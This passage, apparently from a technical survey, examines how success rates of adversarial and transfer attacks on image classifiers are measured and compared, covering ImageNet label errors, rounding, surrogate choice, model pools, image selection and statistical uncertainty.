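Zhao and colleagues included Google Cloud Vision among their targets. This commercial service does not use ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so they could not check its answers against the true labels and instead counted any change in its top label as a success. They tested each attack on 100 images. PGD changed the top label for 55 of them, and an attack called GAPF changed it for 94.

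Under this rule, the service's clean accuracy is 100% by definition, because its answers are compared with its own earlier ones. But a change from "dog" to "Labrador" would count as a successful attack even though both labels are right. Zhao and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable with those for the other models. Liu and colleagues had avoided this problem in their tests on Clarifai by judging the returned labels themselves, which is slower and more subjective.

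A useful check would be to apply random noise of the same size and count how often the label changes. If the noise changed 20% of the labels, much of a 55% attack success rate would reflect unstable top labels.

### When the "true" label is wrong, or one of several

Under all four definitions, the test set's labels can also cause successes to be miscounted. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) report in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that ImageNet's makers collected pictures from the web under a preliminary label, then asked crowd workers only whether the named object was present, without showing them alternative labels. An ImageNet label is therefore evidence that the object appears in the picture, but not that it is the only object or the main one.

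*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recheck of these labels so far. Trained annotators, using suggestions from AI models, relabeled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, from which Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues both drew their test images. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images have more than one valid label.

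Earlier estimates were lower. *When does dough become a bagel? (2022)* cites a label error rate of 5.83%, and the earlier studies that Volkov and colleagues list found several valid labels for between 11.0% and 21.6% of images. Part of the difference comes from how thoroughly annotators searched each image. Volkov and colleagues first asked theirs to label every visible object, but dropped this rule because it produced labels for objects only a few dozen pixels wide. Researchers also disagree about individual images. Kisel and colleagues found that 57.2% of the validation images had been checked by more than one earlier study, but that all the studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the validation set.

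A wrong label affects the attack success rate differently depending on the target's answer before the attack. If the target recognises the object despite the wrong label, the raw rate counts its correct answer as a success for the attacker. The clean-correct rate avoids this error by excluding the image. But the target may have learned the labelling mistake from its training data. For example, ImageNet's "tiger cat" class, meant for striped domestic cats, contains many photographs of tigers. If a model labels such a photograph "tiger cat" and an attack changes the answer to "tiger", all of the target-based rules count a success even though the new answer is correct.

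Images with several valid labels cause a similar problem. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone, each with its own ImageNet class. An attack that changes the prediction from "computer mouse" to "computer keyboard" counts as a success, even though both labels are correct. Some classes are also near-synonyms. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an image model, on training photographs labelled "laptop", it classified 44.6% of them as "notebook" and 35.8% as "laptop".

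A stricter rule would count a success only if f(x′) lies outside the set of all valid labels for the image. Volkov and colleagues score unaltered images this way, treating labels such as "laptop" and "notebook" as equivalent and leaving out images with no valid label. Switching to this scoring barely changed the accuracy of EVA-02, a strong classifier trained on ImageNet labels, which went from 91.33% to 91.38%. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, from 72.54% to 77.64%, so about 5 points of that model's apparent error on unaltered images came from the labels.

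How much this inflates attack success rates is less clear. The effect is probably largest for weak attacks, which may only change a model's answer from one plausible label to another. Some strong attacks move the prediction much further from what the image shows. Zhao and colleagues found that nearly every image altered by an attack called CDA was classified as "harp", though few of those photographs can have contained one.

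### Top-1 and top-5

So far, the model's answer has been its highest-scoring label, the top-1 prediction. ImageNet researchers have also used top-5 scoring, which counts the model as correct if the true label is among its five highest-scoring labels. An untargeted attack then succeeds only if it pushes the true label out of the top five. Every top-5 success is also a top-1 success, so the top-5 success rate can't exceed the top-1 rate.

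Top-5 scoring removes many of the doubtful successes described above. If an attack moves "laptop" from first place to second, behind "notebook", it succeeds under top-1 but fails under top-5. But top-5 scoring makes success easier for targeted attacks, because the target class only has to reach the top five.

The choice also arises outside classification. *On Success and Simplicity (2026)* attacks models that match pictures with captions. It counts an attack as successful when an originally correct match no longer ranks among the top k results, and it reports rates for k = 10. As with top-5, a larger k makes success harder.

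### From decimals to a saved picture

Attack programs usually treat a pixel value as a decimal between 0 and 1, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Saving an adversarial example therefore rounds every value, which can undo the attack. Bu and colleagues tested 20 published tools, comparing each tool's success rate before and after its images were rounded to whole numbers. Fourteen lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. The table shows five of the tools tested on ImageNet models.

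| Attack | Success rate before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| BIM (iterated FGSM) | 100% | 100% |
| GenAttack | 100% | 91% |
| NES-PGD | 100% | 53% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| C&W (L2 version) | 100% | 10% |

These are white-box success rates. Rounding lowers them most for DeepFool and C&W because these attacks search for the smallest change that works. Their images end up just past the point where the label changes, so rounding can push them back. BIM changes pixel values in whole steps, so its images need no rounding.

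Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced the C&W attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They expected rounding to degrade their examples only slightly, proposed a search to repair any that failed, and reported success rates only for valid, rounded images. Bu and colleagues trace this expectation to tests on MNIST digits, but their own figure of 10% comes from ImageNet photographs and the default settings of the published code. An attack's name is therefore not enough to tell whether its success rate was measured after rounding.

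Rounding should affect transfer attacks at 16/255 much less. Xiaosen Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255, so a pixel can end up between two whole-number levels, but rounding moves it by at most half a level, compared with changes of up to 16 levels. The bound itself can also fall between levels. A bound of 0.3 on the decimal scale equals 76.5 levels, which no saved image can match exactly. When Bu and colleagues ran FGSM with this bound on MNIST, rounding eliminated 0.03% of its successes. With a bound of 76/255, it eliminated none.

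*DMS (2024)* proposes a remedy for attacks that are weakened by rounding when the image is saved. It uses the gradient to choose whether to round each value up or down, instead of rounding to the nearest whole number, so that the saved image remains adversarial.

### The target's own resizing and cropping

A deployed classifier rarely receives an image exactly as it was sent. The standard procedure for ResNet-50, for example, resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels and then crops it to the central 224 by 224. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and cropping discards the edges, so both can weaken a perturbation. Li and colleagues found that earlier studies often skipped these steps, either feeding adversarial images straight into the target model or only resizing them to fit.

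To measure the effect of the target models' usual preprocessing, Li and colleagues made adversarial examples with iterated FGSM on ResNet-50, with ε = 8/255. The targets' average accuracy was 86.16% without the preprocessing and 87.79% with it, which correspond to attack success rates of 13.84% and 12.21%. Leaving out the preprocessing therefore raised the apparent rate by more than a tenth. Part of that gap could be clean error. If Li and colleagues selected their 5,000 images with the preprocessing in place, some targets may have misclassified a few without it, even before the attack.

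Whether preprocessing counts as part of the target is partly a matter of convention. Li and colleagues treat it as part of the system under attack and assume that the attacker does not know its details. Zhao and colleagues class it as a kind of defence and test it separately, so they fed the altered images directly into the network. Their 79.6% for PGD against DenseNet-121 is therefore the success rate when the network receives the attacker's pixels unchanged, whereas a real service may preprocess an uploaded picture before classifying it.

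## Which models belong in the average?

In their February 2026 benchmark, Xiaosen Wang and colleagues compare more than 100 transfer attacks on the same 1,000 images, with ε = 16/255. They test the altered images on thirteen systems:

- four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), which process small neighbourhoods of pixels and combine the results;
- four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another;
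- five defences: an adversarially trained model (AT), three systems that clean the image first (HGD, NRP and DiffPure), and RS, which labels many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote.

Each results table has an "Average" column that gives all thirteen systems equal weight. The surrogate is usually ResNet-50, which is also one of the thirteen.

### The surrogate's own score

If w is the white-box success rate on ResNet-50 and t is the mean over the other twelve systems, the published average is

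A = (w + 12t) / 13.

An attack that always fooled ResNet-50 and never fooled any other model would still have an average success rate of 7.7%. The formula gives A − t = (w − t) / 13, so for a given white-box rate, including ResNet-50 inflates the average most for attacks that transfer worst. The last column below excludes ResNet-50.

| Attack | Published average | On ResNet-50 | Average over the other twelve |
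|---|---|---|---|
| SU (targeted) | 10.8% | 100.0% | 3.4% |
| IDAA (targeted) | 8.7% | 34.3% | 6.6% |
| FGSM (untargeted) | 30.3% | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| VA-I-FGSM (untargeted) | 32.3% | 99.4% | 26.7% |
| MI-FGSM (untargeted) | 38.3% | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| OPS (untargeted) | 91.2% | 99.8% | 90.4% |

SU, which works on the whole image and a random crop of it at the same time, gets 7.7 of the 10.8 points in its average from ResNet-50. IDAA, which mixes local regions of adversarial images, fools ResNet-50 only a third of the time but transfers almost twice as well as SU. The published averages rank SU above IDAA, which is the wrong order for comparing transfer.

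Most of the untargeted attacks fool the surrogate, ResNet-50, nearly every time, so including it raises their averages without changing the order much. FGSM is an exception because it often fails even on ResNet-50. Its published average is lower than that of VA-I-FGSM, a later iterative attack, but FGSM does better on the other twelve systems.

The problem grows when an attack uses several surrogates. For the untargeted ensemble attacks, Xiaosen Wang and colleagues computed adversarial examples on all four convolutional networks, so four of the thirteen entries are white-box rates. The baseline, which averages the four models' predictions, has a published mean of 66.8%, but its mean on the nine systems that were not surrogates is 52.2%. MI-FGSM with one surrogate averages 27.7% on the same nine. Using four surrogates instead of one therefore raises the mean by 24.5 points on those nine systems,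 compared with 28.5 points in the published averages.

The targeted version of that baseline has a published average success rate of 26.2%. Almost all of that comes from the four convolutional networks, and the attack averages only 0.3% on the other nine systems. SVRE, an ensemble attack that reduces disagreement between the surrogates' gradients, has a much lower overall average of 9.6% but a higher average on those nine systems, 3.9%.

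Attacks with different surrogates should be compared on targets that none of them used, because leaving out only each attack's own surrogate can still favor one attack. One table in the benchmark contains some attacks that used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and others that used ViT. LL2S, computed on ViT, averages 75.6%, and AWT, computed on ResNet-50, averages 74.4%. Dropping each attack's own surrogate still leaves LL2S tested on ResNet-50, which is fairly easy to fool, and AWT tested on ViT, which is harder. On the eleven systems that neither attack used, AWT is slightly ahead, at 73.5% to 73.3%.

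A model can also influence an attack through tuning, even if it supplies no gradients. For their 2023 benchmark, TA-Bench, Li and colleagues tuned the attacks' settings on 500 separate images using models that also served as targets. They therefore repeated the test on 15 further models. Their conclusions held, except that a different combination of attack and surrogate performed best.

### How the mix of models decides the ranking

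Even without the surrogate, the average depends on which kinds of model it includes. PI-FGSM and IE-FGSM, two untargeted attacks in the February 2026 benchmark, show how much this choice matters. PI-FGSM spreads part of a pixel's change to neighbouring pixels when that change would exceed the bound. IE-FGSM averages the gradient at the current image with the gradient one step ahead.

| Systems in the average | PI-FGSM | IE-FGSM |
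|---|---|---|
| All thirteen, as published | 44.7% | 43.1% |
| Twelve, without ResNet-50 | 40.2% | 38.3% |
| Three other convolutional networks | 64.0% | 58.0% |
| Four transformers | 19.8% | 30.1% |
| Five defences | 42.2% | 33.1% |
| Seven undefended targets | 38.7% | 42.1% |
| Eleven, without ResNet-50 and DiffPure | 40.3% | 40.6% |

PI-FGSM ranks first overall because it does better on convolutional networks and defences, which together outnumber the transformers. Leaving out the defences would put IE-FGSM first. Removing DiffPure alone would be enough to reverse the order, because PI-FGSM succeeds against it 38.3% of the time and IE-FGSM only 13.3%.

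Even with equal weights, some systems influence the ranking more than others. From iterated FGSM to OPS, the success rate rises by 92 percentage points on HGD but by only 21 on AT, so AT does much less to separate the attacks.

Two attacks can have nearly the same overall average but do better on different kinds of models. SGM relies more on the gradient that passes through a network's skip connections, which carry information past a layer. LinBP ignores some of the network's nonlinear steps when it computes the gradient. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their published averages are 46.5% and 46.6%. But LinBP leads on the other three convolutional networks, by 72.1% to 64.9%, and SGM leads on the four transformers, by 33.9% to 30.7%.

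Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in an independent test, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*. They used 18 target models, including the surrogates, and counted a success only if the example had also fooled the surrogate. For examples made on ResNet-50, LinBP averages 80.0% on the other convolutional networks and SGM 70.8%, but on seven transformers SGM averages 16.3% and LinBP 11.4%. Yu and colleagues found several other pairs of attacks whose order reversed with the type of target, and concluded that tests limited to convolutional networks had overestimated transfer.

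### Near-duplicates and families

An equal-weighted average counts each model as separate evidence, even when some models are closely related. Four of the 18 models that Yu and colleagues tested are spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses instead of continuous values. The researchers made all four by converting two convolutional designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-34, in two ways each.

The four spiking networks strongly affect the comparison between LinBP and SGM. Over the 17 targets other than ResNet-50, LinBP leads 42.4% to 39.5%. If the spiking networks count as one model, the lead shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.5. Without them, SGM leads 30.6% to 30.0%. Few attackers are likely to face a spiking network, so there is little reason to give this family almost a quarter of the weight.

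One remedy is to average within each family first, and then average the family means. If there are G families, family g contains n_g models, and r_d is the success rate on model d, the score is

(1 / G) · Σ_g (1 / n_g) · Σ_{d in g} r_d.

Adding a fourth size of the same transformer then changes only the transformer mean, not the family's share of the total. With convolutional networks, transformers and defences as the three families, PI-FGSM stays ahead of IE-FGSM, 42.0% to 40.4%. If the other two families have equal weight, IE-FGSM takes the lead once transformers make up more than about 42% of the total.

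Family averages are no more neutral than model averages. SGM is stronger than LinBP on transformers, which make up seven of the 17 targets but only a quarter of the score when results are averaged over Yu and colleagues' four families. LinBP's lead over SGM therefore grows to 4.6 points. The families are also debatable. Visformer counts as a transformer in the February 2026 benchmark, but it contains convolutional layers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a targeted attack called DeCoWA succeeds 58.3% of the time on Visformer, compared with 7.2% on ViT and 20.7% on VGG-16, which is a convolutional network like ResNet-50.

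No set of weights suits every purpose, so publishing each family's mean separately is safer. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) does this for 31 target models. It divides them into convolutional networks and "metaformers", a broader group that includes transformers, and splits each group by whether the models had adversarial training. Readers can then weight the four resulting groups to match the models they care about.

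Some model pools contain only one architecture family at a time. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-image classifiers, covers 3,500 combinations of dataset, bound, surrogate, target and attack, but it tests each adversarial example only on models from the surrogate's family. Transfer within a family is usually easier than between families, so even a very large number of these tests gives little evidence of how often an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would succeed.

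### The same architecture with different weights

A name such as "ResNet-50" describes a network's design, which can be trained in many ways. Xiaosen Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a library many researchers use to download pretrained models, now offers ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures). These weights resist attacks better than the older ones. The researchers advise setting weights="DEFAULT" to use them.

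This makes the test more demanding, but "DEFAULT" alone doesn't identify the model. It loads whichever weights the library currently treats as its best, and a later release may point to different ones. A paper that gives the exact name of the weights lets others repeat the test. The name also matters when someone compares a new attack with a published number, since testing the new attack on older ResNet-50 weights would make it look better than it is.

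Results from Li and colleagues suggest how much the surrogate's training can matter. Their ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B models share one architecture but were trained differently. With an attack called SE and the same optimisation method, examples made on ViT-B fooled the other models 64.1% of the time on average, compared with 75.3% for BEiT-B and 81.4% for DeiT-B.

Adversarial training can also have a large effect. In *Defense That Attacks*, the targets' mean accuracy ranged from 13% to 48%, depending on whether the surrogates and targets were adversarially trained. But among 68 CIFAR-10 models that all had defences, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found no significant link between a surrogate's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred.

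### The choice of surrogate as a second average

A table with one surrogate is a single row of a larger grid, where any model can be the surrogate and every other model is a target. TA-Bench, by Li and colleagues, covers much of this grid with ten models: five convolutional networks, four transformers and MLP-Mixer. Each model is used in turn as the surrogate against the other nine, at ε = 8/255.

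For each surrogate s, they average the targets' accuracy under attack, where a lower number means a stronger attack:

AA(s) = (1/9) · Σ_{d ≠ s} accuracy of d on examples made on s.

They then summarise the ten values of AA in three ways. AAA is their mean. WAA, the "worst" average accuracy, is the highest of the ten and comes from the surrogate least useful to the attacker. BAA, the "best", is the lowest. The attack success rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

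For Li and colleagues' strongest general-purpose method, which combines several image transformations with momentum, the three scores are:

| Summary | Accuracy of the targets | Attack success rate | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAA | 32.7% | 67.3% | ViT-B |
| AAA | 42.4% | 57.6% | mean of all ten |
| WAA | 58.6% | 41.4% | Inception-v3 |

With the same attack, images and bound, the success rate varies by 26 points depending on the surrogate. ResNet-50, the usual choice, gives 64.3%, almost 7 points above the mean for all ten surrogates. Hanrui Wang and colleagues likewise report that the choice of surrogate alone can produce a high transfer rate.

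The surrogate also affects which attack succeeds more often. FIA and NAA both disrupt features in a network's middle layers, but they estimate the importance of those features differently. With a simple iterated FGSM as the optimiser, FIA does better on two surrogates, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and NAA does better on the other eight. On ResNet-50, the success rates are 31.5% for FIA and 29.7% for NAA. On ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, they are 19.7% and 36.1%. A paper that used only the two older surrogates, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, would have recommended FIA, even though NAA does better on most of the surrogates.

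WAA and BAA need care because not every attack runs on every surrogate. Li and colleagues report that PNA, an attack designed for transformers, has the lowest WAA, at 31.5%, but this is its worst result over only four surrogates. The general-purpose method above has a WAA of 58.6% over ten surrogates, and its worst result on the same four is 45.2%. PNA's figure is still lower on those four, but by 14 points instead of 27.

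Leaving each surrogate out of its own average also means that two surrogates are never averaged over quite the same nine targets. Li and colleagues compare ResNet-50 with ViT-B as surrogates for SGM and find average target accuracies of 31.97% and 28.80%, which favours ViT-B by about 3 points. But the ResNet-50 average includes ViT-B, a difficult target, while the ViT-B average includes ResNet-50. On the eight targets that both surrogates face, the accuracies are 29.9% and 28.6%, so the gap shrinks by more than half, to 1.3 points. ViT-B has a clearer advantage on the hardest of those eight targets, which retains 37.2% accuracy on examples made with ViT-B and 47.7% on examples made with ResNet-50.

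BAA is the score for the best surrogate. An attacker can choose any surrogate, but to pick the best one they need some idea of which will work on the unknown target. Li and colleagues could identify it because they had tested all the targets. AAA is closer to the result for someone who picks one of the ten surrogates at random.

### More surrogates, and which ones

Attackers can avoid relying on one model by computing examples on several at once. Chuan Liu, Huanran Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, increased the number of surrogates from 1 to 64, drawing them at random from a collection of 64 ImageNet classifiers. They made targeted examples from 100 images with ε = 8/255 and tested them on seven other models. The success rate followed

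success rate = α · log T + C,

where T is the number of surrogates. α sets how quickly success grows, and C depends on the conditions of the test, such as the target class. Each doubling of T adds the same number of points. If going from 1 surrogate to 64 added 30 points, each of the six doublings would add 5, and the last 32 surrogates together would help no more than the second one did. The formula has to fail eventually, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

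The extra surrogates help only if the attack can keep their gradients from conflicting. When the researchers used MI-FGSM on many models, the gradients increasingly cancelled out and the attack stalled. They avoided this with a method that pushes the surrogates' gradients toward similar directions. An average over ensemble attacks therefore depends on the number of surrogates and on how each attack combines them.

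With few surrogates, the results also varied widely depending on which models were drawn, so Chuan Liu and colleagues treat their law as a statistical trend. The results were more stable with many surrogates partly because the sets overlapped. Two random sets of 32 models from a collection of 64 share 16 on average, and there is only one possible set of 64. The mathematical argument for the law assumes independently drawn models, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that publicly available ImageNet classifiers don't meet that condition.

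A typical paper uses one to four surrogates, so part of its reported success may come from a lucky choice of surrogates. Repeating the test with several surrogate sets of the same size would show how large that part is.

### Do other benchmarks give the same ranking?

Benchmarks with different pools agree on some attacks. One of them, which fine-tunes a surrogate to obtain a whole distribution of similar models and attacks samples from it, does well in three benchmarks:

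- Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, rank it first for targeted transfer among 30 attacks.
- Li and colleagues find it the best of the methods that retrain the surrogate, when they pair it with their stronger optimiser.
- In the February 2026 benchmark, it leads the untargeted ensemble attacks with 74.1%, or 63.0% without the four convolutional networks.

That is better evidence than any one of the averages, because the three benchmarks differ in their targets and settings.

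Zheng and colleagues rank SIA first for untargeted attacks. SIA applies different transformations to different blocks of the image. In the February 2026 benchmark, it ranks sixth among the attacks that transform the image. Several of the attacks ahead of it are newer than those in BlackboxBench, so the two rankings conflict less than they seem to.

Other disagreements have little to do with the pool of models. Zhao and colleagues found that DI, an early attack that randomly resizes and pads the image, beat later attacks of the same kind, including Admix, when all of them used the same number of transformed copies per step. In the February 2026 benchmark, Admix beats DI, averaging 56.6% to DI's 49.6%, but DEM, which extends DI to several differently resized copies, reaches 68.1%. The two benchmarks are consistent if much of Admix's advantage over DI comes from using more copies.

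On some pools, the best untargeted attacks score too close to 100% for the average to separate them. *RaPA* (2025) tests on ten convolutional networks and six transformers, where an existing attack called CFM already averages 98.2% untargeted success, so its main comparison is of targeted attacks. In the February 2026 pool, OPS is close to the same limit on the seven undefended targets, averaging 96.5%, but averages 82.0% on the five defences.

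In *TransferBench* (2025), Brau, Pintor and colleagues study attacks that use several surrogates and may also query the target. They argue that earlier tests were too optimistic because they ignored the effect of surrogate choice and left out robust targets. The benchmark has 16 scenarios on two datasets, which vary whether the surrogates have similar or different architectures and whether the target is robust. Keeping the scenarios separate shows whether an attack outperforms others generally or only when its surrogates resemble the target.

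## Which images are tested, and how precise is the result?

Many published success rates are measured on 1,000 images from the 2017 competition. The organisers wanted images that no entrant had already used to tune a method. Kurakin and colleagues describe how the organisers collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a trained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. The organisers gave entrants 1,000 of these "ImageNet-compatible" images for development and used a separate, secret set for scoring.

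The development images later became a standard test set, and Xiaosen Wang and colleagues still use them in their February 2026 benchmark. The set includes a target class for each image, so targeted attacks in different papers can aim for the same wrong labels. The images are probably somewhat easier than average to classify, because any image the classifier mislabelled would have failed the manual check unless the organisers corrected its label.

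The other common choice is a sample of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Zhao and colleagues picked 5,000, with five from each class that had enough eligible images. Li and colleagues also used 5,000, and promised to publish the file names so that others could test on the same images.

### Tuning on the same thousand images

Researchers usually try several settings for an attack, such as different step sizes or numbers of transformed copies, before they publish. If they choose the settings using the same images they report results on, some of the apparent gain is luck. Suppose 20 variants of an attack are equally good, and their measured success rates vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of about half a point. The best of the 20 will then score about 0.9 points above its true rate on average, and that lead would disappear on new images.

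The same selection happens between papers when a new attack is more likely to be published if it beats the previous best on the familiar 1,000 images. But the effect grows slowly with the number of variants. The best of 20 equally good variants is expected to gain 0.9 points by luck, and the best of 100 about 1.3 points. Reusing the same images could therefore account for many of the one-point gains in this literature, but hardly for the 53-point gap between MI-FGSM (iterated FGSM with momentum) and OPS in the February 2026 benchmark.

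The remedy is to choose settings on one set of images and report results on another. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) does this for its proposed attack, which changes only a few pixels. It uses the first 500 ImageNet validation images to choose the attack's design and leaves them out of the evaluation.

### What a clean-correct subset leaves out

Testing only images that every model classifies correctly before the attack keeps existing errors from counting as successes, but the success rate then describes only those images.

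Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, applied this rule with seven models, ranging from AlexNet to two vision transformers. Of the 50,000 validation images, 19,025 (38%) passed. An image must pass for every model, so the weakest models have the most influence on which images remain.

The excluded images are probably easier to attack than the rest. Even among the images that were kept, Ozbulak and colleagues found that attacks transferred more often when a model's second most probable label was nearly as probable as its first. The ratio of those two probabilities correlated with the number of surrogate–target pairs on which an adversarial example transferred, at 0.58 for PGD and 0.42 for MI-FGSM. Images that one model gets wrong are likely to have two nearly equally probable labels under some of the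 other models too, so removing them should lower the success rate.

The subset also shrinks whenever someone adds a model that misclassifies some of the images in it. Suppose model A classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack fools it on 300 of those 800, a success rate of 37.5%. A researcher then adds model B, which misclassifies 200 of the 800 before any attack, so 600 images remain. If the attack had fooled model A on 120 of the 200 removed images, 180 successes remain. The success rate against model A falls to 30%, although neither the attack nor model A has changed.

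One alternative is to keep the old subset and report the new model's clean accuracy beside the attack success rate against it, as Zhao and colleagues did for ViT. This keeps the images the same, but the new model misclassifies some of them even without an attack. Publishing the result for every image and model would let readers compute the rate on either set.

### How much the choice of images can matter

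Ozbulak and colleagues used PGD, MI-FGSM and C&W to attack all 19,025 images on each of their seven models, and tested the resulting adversarial images on the other six. For PGD and MI-FGSM, they set ε at 38/255, more than twice the usual 16/255. They then drew 1,000 images at random, computed the success rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. They report that the highest and lowest rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, and warn that random sampling alone can lead to conflicting results.

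The table shows their results for examples made on DenseNet-121 and tested on ResNet-50. The "most confident" tenth of images has the lowest ratios of second-highest to highest probability, and the "least confident" tenth has the highest ratios.

| Attack | Mean over random draws | Lowest and highest of 10,000 draws | Most confident tenth | Least confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 29.4% | 23.9–35.2% | 7.4% | 69.2% |
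| C&W | 15.0% | 10.3–19.8% | 1.7% | 48.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 68.2% | 63.1–72.5% | 53.2% | 81.7% |

The range across 10,000 random draws is about what ordinary sampling error would produce, and it overstates the likely error of a single sample. For a rate of 29.4% on 1,000 images, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The highest and lowest of 10,000 draws should each lie nearly four standard deviations from the mean, which gives a range of about 11 points. The observed range for PGD is 11.3 points. A researcher who draws one sample has about a 95% chance of landing within 3 points of the mean.

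Non-random selection of images matters far more. PGD's success rate differs by 62 points between the tenth of images classified least confidently and the tenth classified most confidently. On the least confident tenth, PGD scores slightly higher than MI-FGSM's average over all images, although MI-FGSM is much stronger when both attacks are tested on the same images.

Ozbulak and colleagues suggest removing images from both ends of the confidence scale, which reduced the largest gap between draws from 12.5 to 7.6 percentage points. But this also changes what the rate measures: with a tenth of the images removed from each end, the mean for PGD falls from 29.4% to 27.1%. Testing more images would reduce the sampling error without changing what is measured.

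Later work supports the view that some images are easier to attack than others. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) measures an image's "attackability" by the smallest alteration that changes the label a model gives it, and finds that different attack methods rank images in nearly the same order. An easy set of images should therefore raise the scores of most attacks together, which distorts comparisons between papers more than comparisons within one.

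In *OTI*, Liang, Liu and Pun (2026) predict attackability without using a classifier's output. Their score adds up the texture inside the main object, so images with small or smooth objects score low, and these tend to be easier to attack. They ranked all 50,000 validation images and attacked the 10% with the lowest scores. At ε = 10/255, the average untargeted success rate was 13.39 percentage points higher than for randomly chosen images. For targeted attacks at 16/255, the difference was 6.79 percentage points.

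Some of the untargeted gain may be clean error. Liang and colleagues count every wrong label after the attack as a success, and they note that small, weakly textured objects are harder to classify even without an attack. Clean errors would contribute much less to the targeted gain, because a model rarely gives the chosen wrong label by accident. All of these results come from a single run.

### How precise is the average?

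A standard error estimates how much a result would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with new samples. Its size depends on whether they would draw new images, new models or both.

Start with new images and the same models. For each image i, let s_i be the share of models that it fools. The success rate is the mean of the s_i over all N images, and its standard error is

SE = sd(s_i) / √N,

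where sd is the standard deviation. In the earlier worked example, five images fooled 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of four models. The standard deviation of those shares is 39.5 points, so the standard error is 39.5/√5, or 17.7 points.

Treating the 20 outcomes in that example as independent would give only 11.2 points, which is too small because an image that fools one model is more likely to fool the others. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) shows that outcomes depend strongly on the image. Its experiment used 1,000 MNIST images of digits, with 100 adversarial examples made from each and tested on 100 models. Transfer varied far less among examples made from the same image than between images.

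Papers rarely publish sd(s_i), but the success rate sets an upper limit on it. For a rate of 33% on 1,000 images and 12 models, sd(s_i) is largest when each image fools either every model or none, and it then equals √(0.33 × 0.67), or 47 points. The standard error is therefore at most 47/√1,000, or about 1.5 points. If all 12,000 outcomes were independent, it would be 0.4 points.

The true value usually lies between these two figures. If every model had the same success rate and the outcomes on any two models had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be 0.9 points. Adding more models can't reduce this error much, because they are all tested on the same images.

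MI-FGSM's average success rate in the February 2026 benchmark is 33%, excluding the surrogate. The rates on the 12 models range from 13.3% to 58.5%, so some images must fool some models but not others. Given those rates, the standard error of the average is at most about 1.2 percentage points.

### If the models are a sample too

A reader who wants to generalize to similar models can treat these 12 as a sample. The 12 rates for MI-FGSM have a standard deviation of 16.3 points, so the standard error of their mean is 16.3/√12, or about 4.7 points. Allowing for new images as well would raise it to at most 4.9 points.

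| What would change in a repeat of the study | Standard error of the 33% |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same images, same models, an attack without randomness) | 0 |
| The 1,000 images | at most 1.5 points |
| The 12 models | about 4.7 points |

The table omits the 0.4-point figure because it would be correct only if outcomes for the same image were unrelated. Testing more images would shrink the 1.5-point figure but hardly change the 4.7-point figure, which mostly reflects real differences between models. The rate for a single new target would typically differ from the mean by about 16 points, an uncertainty that neither figure describes.

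The 4.7 points also depend on the doubtful assumption that the 12 models resemble a random sample of possible targets. Xiaosen Wang and colleagues chose them to cover different types of system, and there is no list of all possible targets to sample from. The figure is therefore a rough guide to how much the average depends on the choice of models. If the pool contains near-duplicates, the figure understates that dependence. If a company runs exactly the models in the pool, only the error from the images matters, because the pool then includes every target.

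A large number of surrogate–target pairs can also make a study look more precise than it is. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* tests 60 detectors in every ordered pair, which gives 3,540 transfer rates for each attack. But each detector is the surrogate in 59 pairs and the target in another 59, so the rates are not independent and the sample size is effectively 60. The paper therefore computes its uncertainty with a jackknife over detectors, which leaves out one detector at a time and measures how much the result changes.

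### Comparing two attacks on the same images

Small tests often can't separate attacks with similar success rates. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tests attacks on AI systems that answer questions about pictures, using 100 images per system. Against Gemini-3.5-Flash, the paper's own attack succeeds 85% of the time and an earlier attack 84%. The 95% interval around the 85% runs from 76.7% to 90.7%, and the paper advises caution about the one-point lead. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same two attacks succeed 70% and 20% of the time, and their intervals are far apart.

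Suppose we test attacks A and B on the same 1,000 images against one target model. A paired comparison looks at the images on which only one attack succeeds, so it uses the fact that both attacks faced the same images, which separate intervals for their success rates do not.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 310 | 40 | 350 |
| A fails | 20 | 630 | 650 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

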